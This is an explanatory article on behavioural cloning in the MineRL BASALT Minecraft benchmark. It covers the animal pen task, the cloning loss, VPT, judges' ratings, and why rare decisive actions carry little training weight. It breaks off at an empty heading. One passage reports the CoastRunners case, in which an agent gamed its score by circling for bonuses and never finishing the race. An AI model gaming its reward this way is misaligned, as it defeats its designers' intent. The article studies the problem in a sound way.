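# Imitation learning from human demonstrations on underspecified tasks, and why cloned agents miss the details

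## Tasks set by a description, and agents trained to copy people doing them

Imitation learning is a family of methods that train a machine to act by copying recorded behaviour, usually people's. Engineers have applied it to drones, self-driving cars, board games and video games. It appeals most when people can show what they want more easily than they can define it, as with many ordinary tasks. An *underspecified task* is one whose description leaves part of what its author wants unsaid or hard to measure, which makes it hard to write a formula for success. An agent that copies people on such a task can learn roughly what to do but still miss conditions that any attentive reader of the description would respect.

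### The animal pen

BASALT (the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) is a set of four such tasks in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a landscape of blocks that they can dig up and build with. It began as a competition held in 2021 and 2022. The tasks are to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a picture of it, build a house that suits a village, and build an animal pen.

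The documentation of MineRL, the software that runs the tasks, describes the pen in one paragraph. The player starts in a village and must build a pen next to one of the houses, with at least two of the same animal inside, which can be chickens, cows, pigs or sheep. The pen needs at least one gate "that allows players to enter and exit easily". It should hold only one type of animal, though the player may kill strays that get in by accident. The player must not harm villagers or existing village structures. The player gets 64 fences, 64 gates and a little food for luring animals, and has 6,000 steps, or five minutes of play.

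*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints the wording for the second contest in full. This wording also allows rabbits and gives examples of harm: taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers.

Human judges, rather than a program, score the result. They read the description, watch videos of two agents in the same world and say which did better. TrueSkill, a rating system, turns many such verdicts into a number for each agent, which ranks the agents against each other but is not a success rate. The judges also answer six yes-or-no questions about each pen. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) lists these questions, which break the description into separate parts.

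| | In the description | What the judges decide |
|---|---|---|
| Gist | Build an animal pen | Is there an enclosure that animals could not escape from? (An empty one counts.) |
| Fine condition | At least two of the same animal | Does the pen hold two or more of one type? |
| Fine condition | No other kind | Does it hold only one type? (An empty pen fails.) |
| Fine condition | A gate | Can players get in and out through a gate? (Jumping the fence from a block does not count.) |
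| Fine condition | Next to a house | Does the pen stand next to a house? |
| Fine condition | No harm to the village | Did the player damage buildings or farms, take penned animals or attack villagers? |

The *gist* of a description is the main thing it asks for. A *fine condition* is any further requirement or prohibition. An agent asked to build an animal pen can satisfy the gist but fail every further requirement if it fences off an empty square of grass in a field and leaves out the gate. It can also satisfy the prohibition on harming the village by accomplishing nothing. Milani and colleagues expect an agent that presses keys at random to score poorly on every question except the one about harm. A good score on that question is therefore weak evidence of ability unless the agent also built a pen.

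### Why nobody writes a reward for it

The usual way to train an agent in a game is reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a program called the *reward function* returns a number after each step, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. For the pen, someone would have to write that program. If it rewarded every fence post the agent placed, a long straight fence that encloses nothing would score as well as a pen. If it rewarded having two cows behind a closed fence, the easiest way to get them might be to take them from a villager's pen, which the rules count as harm. Each fix would need another rule, and it is far from clear how to measure "next to" or "easily".

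Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, attribute the problem to how training uses the reward. A reward function defines the best behaviour in every circumstance, including those its author never considered. They would rather treat it as evidence of what the author wants, which may be flawed or incomplete. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, repeat the standard example of an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It learned to circle forever collecting bonus items and never finished the race.

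The BASALT competition rules forbid extracting extra information from inside the game, so a handwritten reward function would have to detect from the pixels on the screen whether a fence has a gap.

AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, took up these tasks early. Seven members of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, helped launch the contest, according to CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021). In their proposal, Shah and colleagues argue that a powerful agent with a wrongly specified objective could cause a catastrophe, and they suggest learning from people as a natural approach to the problem. They also argue that a law cannot easily define "fair" in a formula, but if such methods worked, it could require that a system's training match what a reasonable person would call fair.

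One of the organisers also gave a more combative motive in the discussion under *BASALT*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The organiser wrote that the safety community claims rewards are hard to specify, and that anyone who believes this should be able to produce tasks on which people fail even when they are free to write rewards. One commenter thought the tasks were simple enough that handwritten rewards or rules of thumb might solve them, though that approach wouldn't scale to harder tasks. Another argued that specifying a reward for a single task is a very different problem from specifying one for a general AI. The organiser admitted being somewhat worried about rules of thumb, and said the team had dropped a couple of candidate tasks for that reason.

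The worry was partly justified. Milani and colleagues report that the winning team of 2022 scripted large parts of its agent by hand, though human players were still rated far above the agent. But the team wrote down actions, not rewards, so its success is little evidence for or against the organiser's claim about rewards.

Without a reward function, developers can still train an agent in two ways. One is to train a *reward model*, a network that learns from human judgements to score behaviour. The other is to train the agent to copy people who can already do the task, which requires no score.

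### Demonstrations, policies and the cloning loss

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, stored as a sequence of observations, each paired with the action the person took at that moment: τ = [s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …]. In BASALT, an observation s is one frame of the player's screen, an action a is the state of the keyboard and mouse, and the recorder saves twenty pairs a second. Milani and colleagues count 2,708 attempts at the pen task in their collection. The average attempt lasts 119 seconds, or roughly 2,400 pairs.

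The players were mostly paid contractors. Before they began, they read the description, its clarifications, and a tip that seeds attract chickens. The collection lists 95% of the pen attempts as successes, but it counts an attempt as a success if the player ended the game by hand instead of dying or running out of time, whether or not the pen had a gate. The organisers did not check every recording, and they acknowledge that some contractors did tasks incorrectly.

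A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. It is usually a neural network that outputs a probability, π(a|s), for every possible action. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), each action is a whole combination of keys. The paper gives the number of combinations as 8,461, although the factors it lists multiply to 8,641. Each combination also specifies whether the mouse moves, and if it does, the network picks one of 121 movements.

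Listing whole combinations helps the network avoid mixing keys that no player pressed together. Suppose that in some situation half the players walk forward while attacking and the other half step left while dropping an item. A network that predicts each of those four keys separately can do no better than give each a 50% chance, so seven times out of eight it produces a combination that no player pressed.

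*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy by supervised learning, which means adjusting a network until it predicts known answers from given inputs. The input here is the observation and the answer is the demonstrator's action. A *cloned agent* is an agent with a policy trained in this way. Training minimises a single quantity, the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here θ is the network's adjustable weights, and the sum runs over all N recorded steps. Baker and colleagues use a plain sum over the steps of one recording, and their policy can use earlier frames as well as the current one. Dividing by N gives the mean and does not change which policy is best for a given set of recordings.

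They first trained their own network on about 70,000 hours of web video. The video didn't include key presses, so a separate network inferred the likely ones. BASALT's recordings include the real key presses, and the cloning baseline for the 2022 contest is their network trained further on those recordings.

### One step of training, one step of acting

For example, a frame might show a player holding a fence post and facing a gap in a half-built fence. The recording shows that the player pressed the right mouse button, which places the post.

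1. The network receives the frame, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and returns its probabilities. Say it gives 0.20 to the combination that the player pressed.
2. The loss for this step is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. Had the network given that action 0.90, the loss would have been 0.11, and at 0.01 it would have been 4.61.
3. The training program averages this figure with the losses of other steps in the batch, works out how each weight affects the average, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. The next time a similar frame comes up, the probability may be 0.22.

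This calculation has no term for a pen or a gate. The gate affects the policy's training only through a few right-clicks at certain frames, and each click has the same weight, 1/N, as a step spent crossing a field.

The policy that minimizes the cloning loss reproduces the demonstrators' mixture of choices. If half of them go after a cow in a given situation and half go after a pig, the best policy also picks each animal half the time, and its loss there stays at ln 2, about 0.69, however much data there is. This matches the group's choices at that moment, but each person who fetched a cow went on to fetch a second cow. An agent that chooses at random again, with equal odds, ends up with one of each half the time. Whether cloning produces pens with one kind of animal therefore depends on whether the policy can still determine, from what it observes or retains, which animal went in first.

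Once training ends, the agent acts on its own. The game renders a frame, the network turns it into probabilities, and the program randomly samples one key combination from them, with a mouse movement if needed. The game then advances by a twentieth of a second and renders the next frame. This repeats up to 6,000 times, or until the agent presses the key that ends the episode. During training, every frame came from people's play, but now each frame follows from the agent's own last action. A small mistake can therefore lead to a view that no demonstrator ever saw, and the recordings contain no example of what to do there.

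### Policies with and without the description

In the setup described so far, the network never receives the text of the task. BASALT worked this way. Teams submitted a separate agent for each of the four tasks, and the cloning baseline took in frames and returned key presses. The demonstrators and judges read the description. A policy of this kind, called a *single-task policy*, is connected to the description only through what the demonstrators did after reading it and through any design choices the engineers based on it, such as the scripts of the 2022 winners.

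A *language-conditioned policy* takes the instruction and its observations as inputs. If g is the instruction, the policy becomes π(a | s, g) and the cloning loss for a step becomes −log π(a | s, g), while the rest of the training step stays the same. One network can then serve many tasks, so a user can ask the same agent for chickens or sheep. In 2021, Shah and colleagues still described Minecraft agents that follow arbitrary instructions as a future goal. In robotics, the common form is the *vision-language-action model*, a language-conditioned policy built on a model already trained on images and text.

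"The agent missed a detail" means different things in these two settings. Suppose a pen ends up with two cows and a sheep in it. If a single-task policy built the pen, it had no instruction to ignore. It could learn the rule about one kind of animal only from a pattern in the recordings. Perhaps players walked past sheep once they had a cow, or killed a sheep that strayed in. Either the agent failed to reproduce that pattern, or the pattern was too faint to find. A clearer description would not change this agent's behavior unless somebody also recorded new demonstrations.

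If a language-conditioned policy built the same pen, it did so with the rule in its input. It is also trained by cloning, so it may have failed for any of the reasons that apply to a single-task policy, but it may also have failed because the words had little influence on what it did. An experimenter can check this by keeping the scene fixed, changing the instruction from cows to chickens, and watching whether the behaviour changes. This test can't be run on a single-task policy, which takes no instruction. The remedy depends on the cause, since more demonstrations of the same kind may help an agent that copied a pattern badly but may do very little for one that can predict the recorded actions from the scene alone.

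### Two other ways to learn from the same recordings

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function under which the demonstrators' choices would have been good ones, then trains a policy to collect that reward. Older versions run one training loop inside another, because they have to train a new agent to test each guess at the reward. IQ-Learn, which the second-placed team of 2021 used, avoids this. As Shah and colleagues explain in their retrospective, it learns a single function from the demonstrations, Q(s, a), which estimates the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s. Q gives both the policy and the reward. The policy picks actions with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), and the reward for a step is Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where V(s′) is the average value of the next situation and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Because Q estimates long-run reward, the method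 takes account of where an action leads, which the cloning loss does not. The team used a version that also lets the agent practise in the game, so that training covers situations the agent gets itself into. But the inferred reward is fitted only to the demonstrations, so if the recordings contain no sign that harming villagers is forbidden, IQ-Learn cannot learn that it is.

*Adversarial imitation* trains two networks against each other, a discriminator and a policy. The discriminator learns to tell the demonstrators' steps from the agent's and outputs D(s, a), the probability that a step came from a person. The policy trains by reinforcement learning to make the two hard to tell apart, for instance with the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), which rises as D(s, a) rises. GAIL is the best-known method of this type, and Baker and colleagues describe its aim as behaviours "indistinguishable from those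 in the target dataset". The agent must practise in the environment throughout, so it too is trained on the consequences of its own mistakes.

Some of the method's apparent success on older benchmarks may not come from imitating the demonstrations, though. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, that began with a discriminator returning the same answer for everything. The agent then earned a constant reward of log 2 per step, which contained no information about the demonstrations. It still reached about a third of expert performance, because success on Hopper depends mostly on staying upright for longer. Surviving longer doesn't help in the same way in a Minecraft village, where an agent can last five minutes without going near a fence.

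### Where a fine condition can get lost

A cloned agent may fail to build the pen that the paragraph describes for at least five reasons. The action that determines whether a condition is met, such as placing the gate, may take up so few of the recorded steps that it barely affects the loss. The task may have several stages, and a policy with a short memory can lose track of which ones it has finished. Small errors may lead the agent into situations that the demonstrations do not cover, where further errors become more likely. The demonstrations may not show that a condition exists, because people who know the rule and people who don't would have acted the same way in every recorded scene. Finally, even a policy that receives the instruction may respond to the scene and make little use of the words.

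## How cloned agents scored on four Minecraft tasks judged by people

People judged BASALT's agents in 2021 and 2022, and in the second year they also answered questions about individual conditions. They rated the plain cloned agent well above one that presses keys at random and far below human players. It is harder to tell whether the cloned agent builds a pen but forgets the gate, or never builds a pen at all.

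### The cave, the waterfall and the house

In the cave task, the player starts on a plain and has three minutes to find a cave without digging down from the surface. The player must end the episode inside the cave. In the waterfall task, the player starts in the mountains with a water bucket and some tools. The player has five minutes to build a beautiful waterfall, move to a spot with a good view and press Escape, which ends the episode and counts as taking a picture of the waterfall. In the house task, the player has twelve minutes and a stock of building materials to build a house in a village. The house should match the village's style and stand in a suitable place. The player should not harm the village, and should finish by turning slowly to show the house's walls and roof.

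The cave task consists almost entirely of getting the general idea right, though the agent must also obey one prohibition and press a key at the right time. The detailed requirements of the waterfall task are mostly matters of taste, since someone has to decide whether the waterfall is beautiful and the view scenic. The house task also depends partly on taste, and like the pen task, it forbids harming the village.

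For the 2022 contest, twenty contractors, paid $20 an hour, and three of the organisers recorded themselves doing all four. Milani and colleagues count the recordings in their dataset paper:

| Task | Time limit | Attempts | Hours | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 3 min | 5,466 | 91 | 60 s |
| Waterfall | 5 min | 4,176 | 97 | 84 s |
| Pen | 5 min | 2,708 | 89 | 119 s |
| House | 12 min | 778 | 85 | 391 s |

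The attempts fill 13,928 video files, because the recorder starts a new file every five minutes. The dataset paper gives a total of 361 hours, but Milani and colleagues wrote in their earlier retrospective on the contest that they had released over 600. Neither paper explains the difference. The lower figure matches the dataset's 26 million pairs, which come to 361 hours at twenty a second. The files take up 651 gigabytes, so the higher figure may be a size mistaken for a duration, but that is only a guess.

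### Video PreTraining, the model behind the 2022 baseline

Ordinary video of people playing Minecraft is abundant and free, but recordings that include key presses are expensive. Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, built Video PreTraining (VPT) to use the ordinary video. They paid contractors to play while a program logged their keys, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers which keys a player pressed at a given moment from the frames before and after it.

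Inferring a player's actions from recorded video is much easier than cloning the player, because the inverse dynamics model can also use the frames that come after each action. If the view swings left, for example, the player moved the mouse left. A cloned policy has to predict the player's next action from the past alone. On recordings kept out of training, the inverse dynamics model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

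The team then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos on the web. They removed videos with overlays, such as a streamer's face, and videos from other game modes, which left the 70,000 hours mentioned earlier. The inverse dynamics model inferred the key presses, and the team trained the policy on the labeled videos with the ordinary cloning loss. The main model has half a billion weights and took about nine days to train on 720 graphics processors.

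Without further training, the model could chop down trees, swim, cross rough ground and hunt animals. It was much weaker at anything that needed a longer plan. The contractors made an average of 5.44 crafting tables per hour of play, and the model made 0.19. The team also didn't pick the videos for animal pens, and some habits of ordinary play might get in the way of building them, since the model had learned to hunt wild animals and take items from village chests.

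*Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Baker and colleagues tried it with recordings of house-building and of the first minutes in a new world. They kept the same loss and changed only the data, yet the fine-tuned agent could make stone tools, which takes people a median of 2.3 minutes.

The organisers produced their 2022 baseline in this way, using the BASALT recordings. The setup instructions for their code, minerllabs' *basalt-2022-behavioural-cloning-baseline*, specify the narrowest of the three VPT models that OpenAI released. The baseline was not meant to test how well cloning can perform. The contest also ran on modest hardware. The organisers retrained each finalist's agents on a single Nvidia K80 graphics processor, with at most four days for all four tasks together.

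### From pairwise verdicts to a rating

TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each agent on each task, an estimate of its skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. When one agent beats another, the winner's estimate goes up and the loser's goes down. An agent's estimate changes more if the result was unexpected or the estimate was very uncertain. In 2022 the organisers also used the ratings to choose which pair of videos to show next, so that each verdict would reduce uncertainty as much as possible.

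The organisers then put the estimates for each task on a common scale:

x̂ = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is an agent's estimate, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of all the estimates on that task. If every agent behaves much the same, σ is tiny and dividing by it would inflate trivial differences, so the organisers never divide by less than 1. An agent's overall score is the average of its four normalised scores.

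A score of zero therefore means that an agent was average for that year's pool, not that it achieved nothing. In 2021 the pool was the eleven agents in the ranking, and their cave scores add up to zero. The 2022 scores can add up to zero only if the pool includes the two human players, who raise the average so much that most machines fall below it. Comparing scores from different years can't show progress or decline, and Shah and colleagues warn against trying.

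The judges also changed. In 2021 a small group of contractors made thousands of comparisons. In 2022 the organisers recruited 65 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each had to pass a quiz about Minecraft and justify every verdict in at least 100 characters. The organisers read the justifications, threw out 417 low-quality answers and kept 3,049.

### The scores in 2022

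The published ranking lists eleven teams, the cloning baseline, an agent that acts at random and two human experts, both of them authors of the dataset paper. These are the scores of the top three teams and the four reference players:

| | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
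| GoUp (1st) | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

(In the text of their retrospective, Milani and colleagues give GoUp an overall score of 2.09. Its four task scores average 0.73 and add up to 2.91, so the 2.09 looks like a mistake.)

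The baseline beats the random agent on every task, by about one point on average. But it scores about two and a half points below the weaker human, so cloning closed less than a third of the gap between the random agent and that human.

The baseline covers 37% of the distance from the random agent to the lower-scoring human on the cave task, 33% on the waterfall, 26% on the pen and 22% on the house. Normalisation doesn't affect these percentages, because it shifts and stretches every score within a task equally. The tasks are in the same order when ranked from shortest to longest by how long people take, which Milani and colleagues use as a rough guide to difficulty. Cloning may plausibly fall further behind as tasks get longer, but four tasks are limited evidence. The distance to the humans is also uncertain, because if people win nearly every match against machines, the verdicts can show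 that the gap is large but not exactly how large.

The baseline beat six of the eleven listed teams on the pen task, including the third-placed team by a narrow margin, but only one on the cave task. The teams had up to four months to improve on the baseline, yet all of them except GoUp scored between −0.45 and 0.02 on the pen. Either they put their effort into other tasks, or nothing they tried helped much.

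Judges could call a draw if they thought neither agent did better, and did so in 28% of comparisons for the cave, 31% for the waterfall, and 44% each for the pen and the house. A draw on the pen can mean that both agents built a good one or that neither built anything. Every machine scored far below the humans on that task, so most draws between machines were probably of the second kind.

### The scores in 2021

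In the first contest, in 2021, judges called a draw in 80% of comparisons, so the ranking below depends heavily on the other 20%. The draw rate has fallen since then, and Milani and colleagues point out that this may be due to new judges as well as better agents.

| | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS (1st) | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| obsidian (2nd) | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
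| NotYourRL (3rd) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

The baseline, an earlier cloned agent without VPT, came eighth of eleven, but the fourth-placed team averaged only 0.26 more. Shah and colleagues put the uncertainty of a single agent's rating at about 0.7. They also think the top three might finish in a different order if the judging were repeated, although all three scored well above the rest.

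KAIROS, which combined learned and hand-written parts, won almost entirely because of its score on the waterfall task. On the pen task it scored well below NotYourRL and obsidian, which both learned from the demonstrations but didn't use plain behavioural cloning. Obsidian used IQ-Learn with practice in the game, and NotYourRL submitted a network that estimates the value of each action, trained by another form of imitation. The best pen-builders that year used some form of imitation, and they scored higher than the plain clone. We can't tell from the scores whether any of their pens had a gate.

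Shah and colleagues found that even on the cave task, which the organisers meant to be the easiest, the best agents were "far from completing the task successfully as often as humans do". On the house task, all eleven agents were nearly tied, with scores between −0.12 and 0.18.

### What the judges had to answer

The organisers also put yes-or-no questions about each player separately, and comparative questions about which player did something better, on the 2022 judges' form to find out what the agents did. Only the yes-or-no questions can show how often an agent met a condition, and their number varies widely across the four tasks.

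For the cave task, judges answered one yes-or-no question about whether the player found and entered a cave. The comparative questions covered speed, movement, searching, noticing caves that came into view, and ending the episode once inside one. No question covered digging down from the surface, although the task description forbids it.

**Waterfall.** Judges recorded whether the player created a waterfall and whether the video ended with the player looking at it. They then compared the location, the picture and how efficiently the players moved. According to the judges' form, players take the picture by throwing a snowball, but according to the contest instructions, agents should press Escape. This may have confused some judges about which moment counted as the picture.

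**House.** Judges answered only one yes-or-no question, which was whether the agent harmed the village. For the rest, they compared agents, including on whose structure looked most like a house, used the right kinds of blocks and better matched the village's style. An agent can win all of these comparisons against an opponent that built nothing, so the answers don't measure how often an agent built a proper house.

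For the pen task, judges answered the six yes-or-no questions introduced earlier. They also compared players on where they put the pen and how well they found animals and got them inside. For all four tasks, judges compared how human the players seemed.

The pen task is therefore the best of the four for separating the gist from the fine conditions. One question covers the gist and five cover the rest, and judges could answer all six without comparing the players. But no question covers whether the animals belong to a permitted species or whether the agent ended the episode when it had finished, though the description includes both conditions.

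### Six conditions at 80% each

The number of conditions matters in itself. Suppose an agent meets each of the six conditions in 80% of its attempts, and that success on one has no bearing on the others. The chance of meeting all six is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

Only about one pen in four meets all six conditions. The agent meets 4.8 of them on average, so the results for any single question overstate how well it builds pens. To get the whole pen right 80% of the time, it would have to meet each condition about 96% of the time.

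The same arithmetic gives the chance that an agent builds an enclosure but misses at least one fine condition:

| Each condition met | All six met | Gist met, a fine condition missed | No enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 48% | 50% |
| 80% | 26% | 54% | 20% |
| 90% | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| 95% | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| 99% | 94% | 5% | 1% |

At 80%, this imaginary agent is exactly as good at the gist as at each detail, but more than half of its videos would show an enclosure with something wrong, because there are five details to get right. Someone watching them might mistakenly conclude that the agent grasps the gist and is careless about details. To show that cloning is especially bad at fine conditions, we would need to find that agents meet a typical fine condition less often than they meet the gist, not just that they usually miss at least one.

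Real conditions aren't independent. An agent that builds no pen can't have two cows in it, and an empty pen fails the questions on both number and type. Failures therefore cluster in the same attempts, which raises the share of attempts that are fully right. In the extreme case, the enclosure, the two animals, the single type, the gate and the house next door all succeed together in 80% of attempts and all fail together in the rest. If the agent also avoids harm in 80% of attempts, independently of the other conditions, 64% of its attempts are fully right, compared with 26% if all six conditions were independent.

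A better builder could easily score worse on the question about harm, because an agent that goes around the village placing fences and leading cows has many chances to damage something.

Six separate averages can't show how often an agent does the whole job. An agent that averages 80% on each of the six questions may get everything right in 80% of its attempts, or in none of them. The dataset from Milani and colleagues includes each judge's answers for each pair of videos, so a researcher could count the attempts that passed all six questions. That count would be more informative than the averages or the TrueSkill rating.

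### Do cloned agents get the gist?

GoUp's waterfalls are the best-documented case of an agent doing the main part of a task but missing the details. Milani and colleagues found that GoUp created waterfalls at a rate close to that of the human players, but did poorly on every other criterion, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture. Its overall waterfall score was 1.21, the highest of any machine but well below the humans' 1.94 and 2.42, so the judges apparently cared about more than whether there was a waterfall.

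However, GoUp scripted large parts of its agent and used learned models mainly for moving around and recognising things, so this shouldn't be counted as a failure of cloning. If a script pours the water in an ugly place, we learn little about what a network can learn from recordings of people choosing nice ones. GoUp had roughly the opposite problem on the cave task. It was reasonably good at searching and at reaching areas likely to have caves, but it still struggled to find one. Milani and colleagues suspect its cave detector was at fault.

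There is less evidence about the plain cloned baseline. Milani and colleagues chart the judges' answers on each question for six players, including the baseline, but the findings they highlight in the text are about GoUp. They report that no machine-learning agent outperformed the humans on any question, but this doesn't show whether the baseline matched people on the gist or how often it built an enclosure.

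In the contest retrospective, Milani and colleagues write that all the 2022 agents could get around the world, and that they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. An agent that can't reliably place blocks can't build a pen, so some of these agents probably failed at the gist of the two building tasks, not just at details like the gate. Through VPT, they had learned from people how to move around in Minecraft.

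The judges' written justifications hint at something similar. In the dataset paper, a program classified each justification as positive, neutral or negative. In comparisons that involved the baseline, 65% were positive, against 63% for the random agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figure for the two humans was about 92%. This evidence is weak because each justification is about both players in a match, so praise for one agent also counts towards its opponent's figure, and because the TrueSkill ratings separate the baseline from the random agent quite clearly. But if the baseline had regularly built recognisable pens and houses, the judges would probably have written about it more warmly than about random key presses.

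The second-placed team later measured success directly, though only on the cave task. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024) compares the team's agent with VPT models fine-tuned by cloning. The agent searches the demonstrations instead of training a new policy. It uses VPT to turn the current view into a list of numbers, finds the demonstrated moment with the most similar list, and copies the person's key presses from there on. It searches again when the current situation differs too much from the demonstrated one, or after a set number of steps.

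The team gave every method the same 100 cave recordings, about 2% of the collection. They picked twenty worlds with caves and ran each agent three times in each world, for three minutes per run. A run counted as a success if the agent spent more than five seconds in a cave, according to an image classifier that was about 98% accurate on single frames.

| Agent | Attempts that reached a cave |
|---|---|
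| Search in the demonstrations | 43% |
| Cloned VPT, narrow | 28% |
| Cloned VPT, medium | 33% |
| Cloned VPT, wide | 24% |
| GAIL | 0% |

The narrow model is the size set in the organisers' baseline code. The differences among the three cloned models probably mean little, because results varied a lot between runs, by about 15 percentage points for the wide model. GAIL, the adversarial method, had to learn its policy from scratch and still had trouble with basic actions after hours of training.

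These figures measure only whether an agent reached a cave. The team disabled the key that ends the episode because it appears so rarely in the recordings that a cloned agent would probably ignore it. An agent could therefore pass without recognizing that it had found a cave, and the test didn't check for digging. The team also didn't run a random agent under the same conditions, so some of the successes may come from walking around for three minutes in a world with caves. The cloned models failed to reach a cave in at least two out of three attempts, even though the worlds were chosen because they had one. More recordings might have helped.

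## Rare actions that decide the outcome carry little weight in training

The cloning loss is an average over all steps, so a policy can have a low loss even if it gets the few steps that decide the outcome wrong. Players end the cave task by pressing Escape, which is one step out of 1,200 in an average recording (60 seconds at 20 steps a second). In an average waterfall recording, pouring the water takes one right-click out of about 1,700 steps. Milani and colleagues find that players typically right-click 20 to 40 times in the waterfall and pen recordings. In the pen, most of those clicks presumably place fences, and only a few place the gate or close it behind the animals.

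### One step in 1,200

Consider only the choice between stopping and carrying on. A perfect policy would give the stop key a probability of 1 on the last frame and 0 on every earlier frame, for a loss of zero. A policy that ignores the screen and stops at random, with probability 1/1,200 at each step, has this loss over one recording:

−ln(1/1,200) − 1,199 × ln(1 − 1/1,200) ≈ 7.09 + 1.00 = 8.09

The loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Averaged over 1,200 steps, it is about 0.007 nats per step, which is the most training can gain by learning when to stop. In the earlier fence post example, raising the probability of the right action from 0.20 to 0.90 saved 1.5 nats on one step. Six such improvements anywhere in the recording would lower the total loss more than perfect stopping would.

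A policy can't realistically predict the exact frame on which a player will stop. Suppose players spend two seconds, or 40 frames, in the cave before they press the key, and nothing on the screen shows which frame will be the last. The best policy then never stops outside the cave and stops with probability 1/40 at each step inside it, for a loss of about 4.7 nats per recording. Recognising a cave as the place to stop therefore lowers the loss by only 3.4 nats per recording, or less than 0.003 nats per step.

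A small weight can make the best policy slow to learn, though it doesn't change which policy is best. On the frame where the player stopped, training raises the network's score for the stop key in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the probability the network gave that key. On every other frame, training lowers the score in proportion to π. Over 1,200 frames with one stop, the single large increase and the 1,199 small decreases cancel when π = 1/1,200. A network that treats all frames alike will settle at this probability, and can improve only by learning to treat cave frames differently.

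The full collection has plenty of examples for learning when to stop. Players ended 93% of the 5,466 cave recordings by hand, so there are roughly 5,000 stop presses in 6.6 million steps. The 100 recordings in the earlier comparison of cloning with search contain at most about 100 stop presses.

Cloned agents can learn some very rare actions. In *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020) describe their entry to the 2019 MineRL competition, an earlier contest that rewarded agents for making a series of tools on the way to a diamond. Crafting a wooden pickaxe made up about 0.01% of the recorded steps, so it was several times rarer than the stop key, but the agents consistently gave it a probability above 50% when they had the materials. They reliably gathered wood and made a crafting table but then rarely placed it, although every placing action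 was more common in the recordings than crafting the pickaxe.

So rarity can't be the whole explanation. How clearly the observation shows when to act probably matters too. The 2019 agents received a list of the items they carried, while BASALT agents see only the screen. A few actions still made a large difference to the score. When Kanervisto and colleagues scripted the crafting steps, the rewards of three agents rose by 30%, 37% and 92%.

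### Stopping too early

The opposite mistake is to press the key before the task is done. An agent that samples its actions has twenty chances a second to do this, and it can't resume the episode afterward.

| Chance of a false stop at each step | Added loss per step | Episodes still running after 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | almost none |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 89% |
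| 0.001% | 0.00001 | 99% |

The second row is 0.999 raised to the power of 1,200. If a policy gives continuing a 99.9% probability at every step, seven episodes in ten will end before an average player would have finished. To keep 95% of episodes running that long, the probability of stopping by mistake at each step must be below about one in 23,000. But inside the cave, the probability of stopping has to rise to a few per cent, or the agent will wander out again.

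Stopping early also hurts results in the other tasks. In the waterfall task, the stop action takes the picture, so an early stop captures whatever the agent is looking at. In the pen and house tasks, judges see whatever the agent has built by then.

Always taking the most likely action instead of sampling avoids false stops, but an agent whose stop probability peaks at 1/40 would then never stop. Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft*, found that sampling mattered a great deal for their cloned agent, an early version of which came second in the 2019 contest. The agent beat a rival training method when it sampled its actions but fell behind that method when it always took the most likely one.

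Shah and colleagues report that Obsidian, the team that placed second in BASALT 2021, kept the stop key but let the agent end an episode only if its probability of doing so exceeded a threshold, because the agent tended to end episodes early. In the example above, a threshold of 1% would block the background rate of 0.1% but allow the 1/40 (2.5%) rate inside the cave. A threshold of 50% would block both. Obsidian had the best cave score that year, but it also used IQ-Learn and a network with memory, and Shah and colleagues don't report a test of the threshold alone.

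The winning team, KAIROS, scripted the ending using an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled frames. Whenever the classifier indicated with high confidence that the agent was in a cave, the agent threw a snowball to end the episode. KAIROS scored about the same as the cloning baseline on this task. A scripted ending can't help much if the agent seldom reaches a cave or if the classifier misidentifies the agent's location.

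### Removing idle steps

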